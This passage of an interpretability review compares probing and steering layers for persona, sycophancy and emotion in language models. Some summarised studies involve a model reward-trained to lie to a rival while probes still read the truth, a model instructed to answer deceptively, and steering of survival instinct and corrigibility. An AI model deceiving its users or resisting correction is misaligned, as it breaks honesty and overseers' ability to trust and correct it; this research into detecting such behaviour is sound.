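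Linear probes identified the kind of sycophancy perfectly from layer 14 on, so their accuracy could not distinguish these layers. The silhouette score, which did vary across them, peaked at layer 18. The effect of removal peaked later, at layer 22 for warmth and layer 26 for approval and conflict avoidance. For warmth, this effect was about 80 times as large at layer 22 as at layer 18.

Jain and colleagues conclude that the model represents the kind of sycophancy first and uses the representation several layers later. That order is plausible, but even the largest effect was only 6.3 percent of the whole layer's effect. They removed the directions only at the last prompt token and measured only the next token. The sycophancy instruction was still in the context, so attention heads above layer 18 could have brought the information back. Fewer layers can do this after a removal at layer 26,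 which might by itself make later removals look more effective.

At layer 18, Jain and colleagues also took a neutral run and added the average difference for each kind of sycophancy along its top eight directions. For approval-seeking, this recovered 98 percent of the full behavioural shift on average, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points across situations. The average was 86 percent for warmth and 40 percent for conflict avoidance, but the standard deviations exceeded 200 points, so those averages mean little. Layer 18, which had the clearest geometry, was therefore a good place to add at least one kind of sycophancy, even though removing it there had almost no effect. They added the directions only at layer 18, so the results don't show whether layer 22 would be better.

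### The best reading and steering layers for emotion

The most direct comparison concerns emotion rather than persona, but researchers read and steer both in the same way. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied three models that accept text, audio and images. For each model, they measured how well probing and steering worked at each layer, then compared the layers where each peaked.

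The probe curve is somewhat unusual because it measures how well emotion probes transfer between media. Wang and colleagues collected 375 examples of five emotions, averaged the activity over all tokens of each example, trained probes on audio or images, and tested them on text. The best reading layer in Qwen2.5-Omni is therefore the one where this transfer to text works best, and a probe trained on text could peak at a different layer.

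For steering, they used the difference between the mean activations for examples of an emotion and for neutral examples, after removing the two directions along which the examples varied most. They scaled the vector to 12 percent of the residual stream's length at the steered layer. A separate classifier estimated the probability that each generated text expressed the emotion.

| Model (layers) | Best probe layer (depth) | Best steering layer (depth) | Gap | Correlation of the two curves |
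|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (28) | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 7 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal (32) | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 10 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 (36) | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 9 | 0.36 |

The best steering layers lie between depths of 0.48 and 0.74, while the best probe layers range from 0.29 to 1.00. The paper reports these depths using the same convention as Raj, so layer 20 of 28 is at 0.74 instead of 0.71.

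Wang and colleagues decided in advance to call the curves dissociated if their correlation was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. All three models met the second criterion but not the first, so layers where probes read emotion better still tended to steer it better. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line relationship with probe accuracy would account for 13% to 30% of the variation in steering.

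The distance between peaks can also exaggerate the disagreement when one curve is nearly flat. In Qwen, the probe first came within 5 percent of its maximum accuracy at layer 20, which was also the best layer for steering. Choosing the first layer within 5 percent of the maximum would therefore have worked in Qwen, but it would fail in MiniCPM, where the probe peaks nine layers before the best steering layer.

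### The 26-fold gap

The paper's headline figure is that steering in the middle of Qwen has about 26 times the effect of steering at the best probe layer. It comes from an experiment on joy with 30 prompts, where the effect is the change in the classifier's probability of joy.

| Layers steered | Effect | 95% interval | Effect of a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
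| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

The 26-fold gap compares steering four layers with steering layer 27 alone. Each of the four received a vector of the same relative length as layer 27 did, so the total intervention was larger. Steering layer 18 alone has about 7 times the effect of steering layer 27, and steering all four layers multiplies the effect by another 3.6. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to position and not to the number of layers, but both contribute. Steering four late layers would have been a fairer comparison, but they did not test this.

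Even the factor of 7 is unreliable, because the interval for layer 18 just includes zero and overlaps with the one for layer 27. A ratio also means little when its denominator is close to zero. For example, subtracting the random-vector effects first increases the 26-fold gap to more than 300-fold in the same experiment.

The full sweep is better evidence that layer 27 is a poor choice for steering. Wang and colleagues steered Qwen at each of its 28 layters with three emotions and two strengths, generating 16,800 texts. The effect for joy peaked at +0.194 at layer 18, and effects were near zero at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. Anger peaked at layer 17 and sadness at layer 20, with smaller effects of +0.079 and +0.040. The best layer across all emotions was 18 at the lower strength and 20 at the higher one.

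The result for MiniCPM is weaker. Steering joy at layers 14, 18, 22 and 27 together had an effect of +0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.122. In Phi-4, steering at a similar set of four layers had an effect of +0.415. Since steering around MiniCPM's supposed peak had no clear effect, the location of that peak is weak evidence, and the claim that the best steering depth is stable across architectures rests mainly on two models.

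### Readability multiplied by the remaining layers

Wang and colleagues propose that steering at a layer requires two things. The emotion must be readable there, and enough layers must remain to act on the change. They write this as

steer(l) ∝ max(0, probe(l) − θ) × max(0, L − l − τ)

where probe(l) is the probe's accuracy at layer l, L is the number of the last layer, θ is a minimum accuracy and τ is a minimum number of remaining layers. Suppose the last layer is 27, θ is 0.5 and τ is 0. If accuracy is 0.52 at layer 12, 0.60 at layer 19 and 0.64 at layer 26, the scores are 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, 0.10 × 8 = 0.80 and 0.14 × 1 = 0.14. The formula favours layer 19, although the probe does better at layer 26.

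Wang and colleagues fitted θ and τ separately for each model. The predicted peak was correct in Qwen, at layer 20, and one layer off in Phi-4, at 16 instead of 15. Such matches are fairly easy to get when two free parameters are fitted to one peak. The fitted τ, the number of layers needed, was 0 in Qwen and 14 in Phi-4, so it is also hard to see it as a general property of these networks.

In MiniCPM, the formula predicted that steering would peak at layer 10, but the measured peak was layer 19. No other choice of θ and τ could have fixed this. Layer 10 has the highest probe accuracy and more layers after it than layer 19, so neither factor can favour layer 19. More generally, the formula can't predict a steering peak that comes after the probe peak. Wang and colleagues suggest that a third factor is missing, a minimum depth below which steering doesn't work even if the emotion is already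 readable. Steering was weak in MiniCPM, so noise in the measured peak could also explain the mismatch.

They also used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to see which tokens already rank highest. In Qwen, the word for the target emotion typically entered the top 50 tokens at layer 23. They infer that steering at layer 27 comes too late because the next word is largely determined by then. The timing fits that explanation, but the logit lens doesn't test it, because it only reads activations and doesn't change them.

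### Choosing layers by d′

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, found that separability can replace most of a steering sweep. They used the discriminability index d′, which is Cohen's d measured along the steering direction. They first rescaled each projection so that the mean without the behaviour falls at −1 and the mean with it at +1. For an activation a, with μ as the midpoint between the two means and v as the difference between them, the rescaled position is

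κ = 2(a − μ) · v / ‖v‖²

The gap between the means is now always 2, so d′ is 2 divided by the typical spread within the groups. A spread of 0.65 gives a d′ of about 3.1. The calculation needs no extra runs of the model.

Hundia and colleagues tested sycophancy, hallucination, survival instinct, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and a preference for immediate rewards in three models. A full search covered layers 10 to 31 at five strengths, or 110 settings for each behaviour. They asked how much of the best layer's improvement they could recover by steering only at the layer with the highest d′, or by steering at the top three and keeping whichever did best on validation examples:

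share recovered = (chosen layer − unsteered) / (best layer − unsteered)

These are the medians across the combinations of behaviour and model.

| Answer format | Token that supplies the vector | Highest d′ | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text | Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text | Last prompt token | 80% | 99% |
| Free text | Last response token | 33% | 90% |

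Sycophancy in free text was close to the median. With vectors averaged over the response, steering at the single layer with the highest d′ recovered 88 to 98 percent of the best improvement in each model. In multiple choice, steering at that layer slightly lowered sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.86 to 0.82, but even the best layer raised it only to 0.88. Hallucination was a more serious exception. In Llama, the score rose from 0.36 to 0.48 at the layer with the highest d′ and to 0.66 with the best of three, while the full search reached 0.80.

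The table doesn't show how much of this success is due to d′. Hundia and colleagues compared their choice with a full search, but not with a random layer or a fixed middle layer. They had also excluded the earliest layers, which tend to steer poorly, so even a random choice among the rest might have recovered a good part of the improvement. Taking the best of three also helps, because it uses steering results as well as readings.

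Another of their experiments found the opposite mismatch, showing that a layer can be a good place to steer a behaviour even if it is a poor place to detect it in individual answers. After steering the model on a multiple-choice question, they reran it without steering on the finished answer and checked which side of the midpoint the activation fell on. For survival instinct in Llama and Qwen, the layer with the highest d′ steered as well as any layer in the search, but the activation there barely indicated which answer the model had given. Across the three models, the correlation between activation and answer was between −0.07 and 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy, compared with at least 0.92 for the other behaviours.

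### Alignment and spread between examples

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how similar a concept's direction is across examples. For each concept, they compared activity at the last prompt token under five pairs of opposing prompts and 100 questions, which gave 500 difference vectors per layer. Their alignment score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of these vectors. It is close to 1 if the vectors all point the same way and close to 0 if their directions are unrelated.

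They tested 20 concepts, including apathetic and anthropomorphic styles, in three models. A search algorithm tried combinations of layer and steering strength, using either all layers or only the 15 with the highest alignment scores. Restricting the search reduced the average number of trials needed to reach 95 percent of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2, and changed the final score by only 0.16 points out of 100. In Llama 3.3 70B, the restriction excluded more than four-fifths of the layers.

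The restriction noticeably hurt steering in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case. Robertson and colleagues found that this happened mainly when the alignment profile at the last prompt token was only weakly related to the profile over the response tokens. They built their steering vectors from the response tokens, so in these cases the activity they used to rank layers differed from the activity they used to steer.

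In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite approach and favour layers where the examples differ more from one another. They rescale each coordinate to a common spread, subtract the two activations in each pair and treat the differences as points. The layer's score is the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight lines between points that connects them all. They call the method topological because this length also measures how the points join into larger clusters as the distance allowed between neighbours grows.

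They prove that if the class means stay fixed while individual examples vary more, this score rises and separability falls. The two methods can therefore rank layers in opposite orders, but the proof doesn't show which order is better for steering.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on six persona tasks in five models. The table shows the average probability, in percent, of the intended answer when they steered one layer. The direction-only version rescales every difference vector to length 1 before measuring the tree.

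| Model | Unsteered | Most separable layer | Random layer | Longest tree | Longest tree, direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 72.8 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3 | 61.1 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 82.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| Average | 75.3 | 76.5 | 76.6 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

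In three of the five models, the most separable layer did worse than a random layer, and on average the two were almost equal. This is hard to reconcile with the success of d′, because the two studies rank layers by almost the same quantity. Nguyen and colleagues' separability score divides the variation between the two groups by the total variation along the steering direction. For groups of equal size, the score equals d′² / (d′² + 4), so it rises whenever d′ rises.

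Differences in steering strength may explain part of the conflict. Hundia and colleagues tried five strengths at every layer, while Nguyen and colleagues used a fixed multiplier of 1, which could miss a separable layer that needs stronger steering. Most effects in Nguyen and colleagues' table are also small. In the two larger Qwen models, no method improved on the unsteered model by even one point, so it is hard to tell a good selection rule from a bad one using those models.

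The direction-only tree also conflicts with Robertson and colleagues' alignment score. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. High alignment therefore means short distances and usually a short tree, which Nguyen and colleagues' method would rank low. The two studies differ in tasks, models and search procedures. Testing both scores on the same steering sweep would show whether either works outside its original setting.

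### Why a good shortlist can miss the best layer

Some of the disagreement about reading and steering comes from treating accuracy and separability as the same measure. If two groups have normal distributions with equal spread and means d standard deviations apart, a threshold halfway between the means classifies a share Φ(d / 2) correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy is then 97.7 percent for a d of 4, 99.9 percent for 6 and more than 99.999 percent for 9. On the 60 prompts that Li and colleagues used, layers with a d of 6 and a d of 9 would almost always both score 100 percent.

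Accuracy therefore hits a ceiling, as it did for instructed traits, while separability still varies across layers. If twenty layers score about 100 percent, which one scores highest is a matter of chance, and it may well be a late layer where steering is weak. Cohen's d and d′ can still rank those layers.

Separability can also help narrow the search for a steering layer without being what makes steering work. At an early layer, information about the persona may not yet have reached the token, in which case the difference in means is mostly noise and adding it does little. Ranking by separability removes such layers, which is enough to make a shortlist much better than the full set. But the most separable layer on the shortlist may not be the best one to steer, because late layers can keep the persona readable after most of the computation that could use it has happened. That would explain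 both the positive correlations in Wang and colleagues' sweep and the near-zero effect at their best probe layer.

A readable layer also doesn't guarantee a useful vector, as the failure of steering with probe weights in the small Llama models showed.

Steering a few layers away from the best one loses more of the improvement when steering weakens sharply away from its peak. Hundia and colleagues measured the improvement lost, while Wang and colleagues counted the layers between two peaks. A layer three away from the best can recover almost all of the improvement if the steering curve is broad, but very little if it is as narrow as the one Feng and colleagues found for carelessness in Qwen2.5-7B.

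The evidence favours ranking layers by d′ and then steering at several candidates, including at least one from the middle of the network in case the ranking fails. Testing whether separability itself makes a layer better to steer would take a different experiment, one that compares well-separated and poorly separated layers at similar depths and tunes the steering strength at each.

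## What can a layer-by-layer probe curve show about where character is computed?

A probe curve shows the layer at which a persona label becomes linearly readable at one token. It doesn't show that the model works out the persona at that layer, because a layer can make the label readable just by copying it from another token. Like any probe result, it also doesn't show that the model uses the information, since later layers carry it forward whether or not anything uses it. The probe may also have learned to recognize the instruction instead of the character.

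### A toy network with two probe curves

A hypothetical network has eight layers, represents each token with three numbers, and uses no normalization. Given the prompt "Talk like a pirate:" or "Talk like a banker:", it outputs either "Ahoy" or "Hello". The embedding of "pirate" is (1, 0, 0), and the embedding of "banker" is (−1, 0, 0). The final colon starts at (0, 0, 0) in both prompts.

Only two components have any effect. An attention head at layer 4 doubles the first number of the persona word and adds the result to the colon's second number. An MLP at layer 7 triples the colon's second number and adds the result to the third. The score for "Ahoy" minus the score for "Hello" equals the colon's third number, which ends at 6 for the pirate and −6 for the banker.

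The table tracks the pirate prompt. Each "if erased" column gives the final score when a researcher sets one number to zero after the given layer. In one column it is the first number at the persona word, and in the other it is the second number at the colon.

| After layer | Persona word | Probe accuracy | Score if erased | Colon | Probe accuracy | Score if erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
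| 0–3 | (1, 0, 0) | 100% | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 50% | 6 |
| 4–6 | (1, 0, 0) | 100% | 6 | (0, 2, 0) | 100% | 0 |
| 7–8 | (1, 0, 0) | 100% | 6 | (0, 2, 6) | 100% | 6 |

The probe is perfect at the persona word at every depth because the two words have different embeddings before the first layer. Its accuracy at the colon jumps at layer 4, where the head copies the information from the persona word. Layers 5, 6 and 8 write nothing, but the probe is as accurate there as at layer 4 because the residual stream keeps what layer 4 wrote.

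Neither probe curve changes at layer 7, the only layer that turns the persona into a choice of words. Deleting that layer's MLP would leave both curves unchanged, but the network would no longer prefer "Ahoy" to "Hello".

Erasing the persona information gives a different result from probing for it. Erasure at the persona word matters only until layer 4 has copied the information, and erasure at the colon matters only until layer 7 has used it. After those layers, a probe can still read the information perfectly at each position, but the information has no effect.

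### What depth adds

Attention heads can move more information between tokens with each layer. This alone could produce the curve Ju and colleagues measured at the last prompt token, which rises through the lower layers and then stays flat, much like the curve at the colon.

The form of the information about the persona can also change with depth. Suppose a prompt asks the model to act "like" or "unlike" a pirate or a banker, where "unlike a banker" means like a pirate and "unlike a pirate" means like a banker. Let a be 1 for "pirate" and −1 for "banker", and let b be 1 for "like" and −1 for "unlike". The requested persona is then the product ab, which is 1 for a pirate and −1 for a banker.

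No linear probe can recover this product from a and b. If a probe has offset c, its scores for the two pirate cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do its scores for the two banker cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A working probe would need a positive sum for the pirates and a negative one for the bankers. An MLP can compute |a + b| − |a − b|, which is 2 for pirates and −2 for bankers, and a linear probe then succeeds from that layer onward.

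So a rise in the curve can reflect information moving between tokens or a computation. Probing for a and b separately helps distinguish these cases. If both are readable at a token several layers before their product is, a missing input can't explain the delay, although the model could still have computed the product at another token and copied it over.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) found a delay of this kind in Gemma-2-9B. When the prompt stated a secret bit, 0 or 1, a probe at the last prompt token could read it by layer 4 (depth 0.10). In a harder version, the prompt gave the lengths of two queues and a rule, for instance that the bit is 1 if queue P is shorter than queue Q. In that version, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 (depth 0.38) before rising to a perfect score. By the same logic, a persona that the model has to infer from hints should become readable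 at a later layer than one the prompt names.

### Probes that read the instruction

A probe can tell prompted personas apart by the wording of their prompts rather than by character, a problem called leakage. In one of Moskvoretskii and colleagues' prompt pairs for evil, the malicious description of Alex mentions harm, suffering and malice, while its counterpart mentions an ethical compass and human wellbeing. A classifier that only counted words could separate the two. Attention heads can carry traces of those words to any later token, so high accuracy at the last prompt token may show only that information about the wording has reached it.

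The position at which activations are recorded affects how much of the prompt's wording can leak into a probe's results. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of how steering affects short exam-style answers, computed trait vectors from the whole prompt, from its last token and from the response. An average over the whole prompt includes the words of the instruction. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) reduces this problem by using system prompts in which a single token distinguishes each identity, though a probe could still detect that token.

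Leakage can occur even when the prompt names no persona. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo-3-7B-Instruct 1,652 requests for advice. They trained a probe at the last prompt token to predict whether comfort, a constructive challenge or practical help would suit the situation, using labels derived from human replies. The probe averaged 65.4 percent accuracy across the three classes, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. But a probe on the input embeddings alone reached 59.9 percent, so more than four-fifths of the improvement over guessing was available before the first layer.

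The same experiment shows that a model may not act on information that a probe can read from its layers. The model's replies took the intended approach 30.8 percent of the time. The gap between the probe and the replies was larger for challenges. The probe identified 75 percent of the cases that called for one, but the model challenged the person constructively in only 5 percent of them. After Kumar, Vold and colleagues trained the model to imitate human replies, the probe's accuracy rose to 67.8 percent while the replies' accuracy fell to 23.4 percent.

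### Held-out wordings and conflicting labels

A simple check for leakage is to test the probe on wordings absent from its training data. Jayabahu trained a probe on two of the four templates for the inferred bit and tested it on the other two. Its AUC was between 0.93 and 0.98 from layer 28 on, so it had not just memorized the templates. A demanding version of this test for personas would train the probe on descriptions of a character and test it on prompts that convey the same character through example dialogue.

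New wordings can't show which of two labels a probe has learned if the labels always agree. In Jayabahu's main experiment, the model was supposed to tell an ally the true secret bit and give a rival the opposite answer. For allies, the true bit and the answer the model was supposed to give are the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be reading either one.

Jayabahu trained a Gemma-2-9B model with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. In conversations with the rival, a final-layer probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit. It ranked almost every pair of cases backwards, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the true bit was still readable. That probe also had about twice as many training examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from separating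 the labels.

Persona datasets often have the same ambiguity. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, Lu and colleagues and *Persona Matters* all used judge filters that make it worse by removing many of the cases where the instruction and the behaviour disagree. Those are the cases that could show which of the two a probe detects. A useful test set would include responses where the model stayed in its usual character despite a villain prompt, and responses that turned malicious without one.

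A probe's predictions can also be biased toward the persona it was trained on. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict how much a model in a given persona likes various tasks, then applied them while the model played another persona. In 28 of 30 pairings, the predictions correlated more with the training persona's preferences than with the default Assistant's (0.67 versus 0.38 on average). The bias remained after the study controlled for the current persona's preferences.

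### Control tasks with random labels

The concern that a probe might learn a task by itself predates work on personas. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such tags only by memorizing which word has which tag. They defined selectivity as

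selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real tags and 71.2 percent on random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3 percent on real tags and 92.8 percent on random ones. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 points for the neural network.

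The control task also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe's accuracy was slightly lower on the second layer (96.6 percent) than on the first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

Later work disputed what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve the task by returning the tag each word had in training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights, so the score depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still recommends control tasks as a baseline.

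A researcher could check a persona curve by giving each instruction wording a random label and plotting the probe's accuracy on those labels at every layer. Because this control accuracy depends on the representation, it would show how easily a probe can recognize the wording at each depth. With only ten instructions and thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling. If the test set contains the same ten instructions, the probe may well score close to 100 percent on random labels, and selectivity (persona accuracy minus control accuracy) would then be near zero. Shuffling labels separately for each response would not reveal this, because the same instruction would appear under both labels and the probe would have no consistent label to memorize.

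### Using one probe at several layers

A layer sweep usually trains a new probe at each layer, so a flat curve looks the same whether the network carries one direction forward unchanged or keeps rewriting the information in new directions. Testing a probe from one layer on the others can distinguish the two. In the toy network, a probe trained on the colon's activations after layer 4 works without changes through layer 8.

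Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found the opposite for probes that predict whether a model will answer a logic question correctly. They trained the probes on the first fifth of the layers and applied them to the last two-fifths. The error rate rose from 0.75 to 86.1 percent in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and from 3.2 to 86.3 percent in Gemma-4-E4B. With two classes, an error rate this far above 50 percent means that the early boundary systematically puts examples on the wrong side in late layers. They caution that a general shift in the activations could contribute. The label could still be readable in late layers along another direction.

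Retraining the probe can itself create differences. Jayabahu compared 14 system prompts for Llama-3.1-8B at the final layer. Probes retrained for each prompt had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, though both were perfect on new conversations with allies. A dip in a layer curve could likewise come from the retrained probe rather than from a loss of information. Fixed probes can also fail, and one trained on stated bits scored as low as 0.282 on inferred ones, so it is safer to report curves from both kinds of probe.

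Another option is to probe what each component writes instead of the accumulated stream. In the toy network this removes the plateau, because only the head at layer 4 and the MLP at layer 7 write anything. In a real network, once the persona has reached a token, almost every later component receives it as input, and that component's output will probably differ a little between personas. Probes might succeed on most of those outputs, so the size and direction of what a component writes matter more than whether a probe can classify it.

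### Erasing what the probe reads

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing whether a model uses information by removing it. They worked with BERT, a 12-layer model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

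At BERT's last layer, probes could identify both parts of speech and the beginnings of phrases. Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut the model's word prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent, while the random control cut it only to 89.7 percent. Removing information about phrase beginnings barely changed accuracy, from 94.0 to 94.2 percent, although the probe had identified them with 85 percent accuracy. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property reduced word prediction accuracy.

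Elazar and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information at earlier layers. When BERT had to guess hidden words, erasing it did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers. Removal therefore sometimes mattered most at a layer where probes could not read the property accurately.

When the words were visible, later layers largely restored what an early erasure had removed. Probes at higher layers scored 6 to 13 points below their normal accuracy after an erasure at any of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points below it after an erasure at a later layer. Similarly, if a researcher clears the colon's second number after layer 3 of the toy network, layer 4 fills it in anyway. An erasure may therefore have no effect because it was made too early and later layers restored the information.

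The damage from erasing a direction can also be misleading. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe detected these failures with 71.6 percent accuracy, compared with 66.7 percent for always guessing the more common class. None of 29 steering settings corrected them. Erasing the direction lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 points, while ten random erasures left it almost unchanged.

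Liu attributes the damage to the direction's heavy overlap with activity the model needs to answer any question. If so, the damage shows that the model needs something along that direction, but that something may not be the signal the probe was trained to find. There also isn't always one obvious direction to erase. In the same study, the probe's weights and the difference in means classified types of failure almost equally well, at 51.2 and 51.5 percent, although their cosine similarity was only 0.23 to 0.54.

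### A syntax study in which patching worked and steering did not

Activation patching doesn't require finding a direction, because it copies the whole vector from one prompt to another. In the toy network, copying the vector at the colon in the pirate prompt after any layer from 4 to 8 makes the banker prompt produce "Ahoy". Patching the persona word works only up to layer 3. Together, these results show when the information moves from the persona word to the colon. They don't show that layer 7 uses it, because patching the colon works both before and after that layer.

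In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) compared probing, steering and patching on a question of grammar. Mary leaves in "John told Mary to leave", but John leaves in "John promised Mary to leave", even though Mary is the nearer noun. They wrote 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German. On the "promised" type, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct answered only 25 percent of questions correctly, while the best probe reached 90 percent.

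They then tried to correct the model by steering at layer 16 of 28, where the probe worked best overall. They used both the probe's weights and the difference in means, at strengths from −5 to 5. None of the 18 wrong answers changed.

In the patching experiment, they inserted activity from another sentence of the same type at the two names and the verb. They measured how much more often this corrected an answer when the donor sentence had the right solution than when it had the wrong one. This advantage was −0.05 at layer 20 and +0.37 at layer 26. In Qwen3-14B Instruct it peaked at layer 27 of 40, again ten layers after the best probe layer. In two base models it peaked within about two layers of the best probe layer. Lu, Wang and Huang conclude that instruction tuning moves the usable form of the information to later layers.

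The patching result is further evidence that reading and changing can work best at different layers. The failure of steering is harder to interpret because the steering test used the probe's layer, ten layers before the successful patch, so the two tests differed in layer as well as method. Patching also replaced whole vectors at three tokens, while steering added one direction at two.

Leakage is another possible explanation. When Lu, Wang and Huang held out each verb in turn, the probes for "promised" sentences failed in all six smaller models, including Qwen3-0.6B Instruct. Those probes had apparently learned which verbs go with which answer, and steering along a direction that mostly identifies the verb would be unlikely to change who leaves. Only Qwen3-14B Instruct passed the test, with probe accuracy above 90 percent on new verbs across layers 12 to 25.

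### Features a probe relies on and features that change the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a probe affect behaviour. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and recorded its activity at the last prompt token in layer 20 (depth 0.48). A truth probe on this activity separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. They ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder twice, once by how closely each feature aligned with the probe's direction and once by how strongly a small change in it shifted the model's preference for "True" over "False".

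The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though chance would have produced fewer than one. Tiwari and colleagues then removed different sets of 16 features, counted how often the model's answer flipped, and measured the relative change in the probe's score.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe, counting how active each feature is | 17.6% | 0.399 |
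| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Strongest response to small changes | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed its score more than three times as much as the shared features did, but flipped half as many answers. This is partly because alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 5 adds 1.5. The set in the top row was selected partly by activity, and it flipped the most answers.

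Removing the whole truth direction flipped 18.1 percent of answers, so the direction does affect behaviour. The study shows only that the probe's largest weights are a poor guide to the features that matter, not that the model ignores what the probe reads. The difference between shared features and those that ranked high only for the probe also narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then flipped 12.2 percent of answers, and probe-only features flipped 8.5 percent. All of these results come from one layer of one model.

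A flipped answer is also weak evidence that an intervention has changed how the model handles truth. In one test that removed the shared features, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", so the removal mostly pushed the model towards one answer. Yuan and Vlachos saw a more extreme case when they steered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at layer 13 of 16. The vector seemed to fix the model's inability to recognize contradictions, but it also made the model report contradictions that weren't there. On logic problems that the model had solved with 99.6 percent accuracy, this cut accuracy to 40.4 percent.

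Persona steering in late layers could fail in the same way. In the toy network, the difference in means at the colon after layer 7 is (0, 4, 12). Adding it to the banker's activity produces "Ahoy", but only because the 12 changes the word score directly. No later layer uses the 4, which represents the persona.

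## Which parts of the network write the persona into the residual stream?

In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, three attention heads in a single layer seem to write a large part of the persona direction that lasts to the end of the network. Work on other models suggests that early MLPs build a richer representation of the word that names the persona, attention carries that information to later tokens, and MLPs near the end turn it into output. But the evidence for these steps comes from different models and tasks, and in larger models several layers write the persona.

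The studies in this section copy, remove or strengthen the output of particular heads, MLPs and features to find which ones write the persona into the residual stream. Probes can't identify these components, because the persona stays readable many layers after a component writes it.

### Changing one word of the prompt

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, by Ansh Poonia and Maeghal Jain, traces how a single persona word affects a model's answers. Their system prompts read "You are a good student", each with "good" replaced by one of 16 words. Four are racial or national identities (such as Asian), four are colours (such as Brown), four are compliments (such as bright) and four are insults (such as dull). A baseline prompt reads "You are a helpful assistant". Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which has 16 layers, answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions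 from MMLU under each prompt.

Poonia and Jain then chose ten pairs of prompts. For each pair, they kept only the questions that the model got right with the first prompt and wrong with the second. They reran the second prompt, replaced the output of one MLP or attention layer with its output from the first run, and measured how much this favoured the correct letter:

Δ = (change in the correct letter's logit) − (change in the average logit of the four letters)

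A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. If patching raises the correct letter's logit from 10.0 to 10.4 and the average logit from 9.5 to 9.6, Δ is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Because the average is subtracted, a component scores higher for lowering the wrong answers' logits as well as for raising the right one's.

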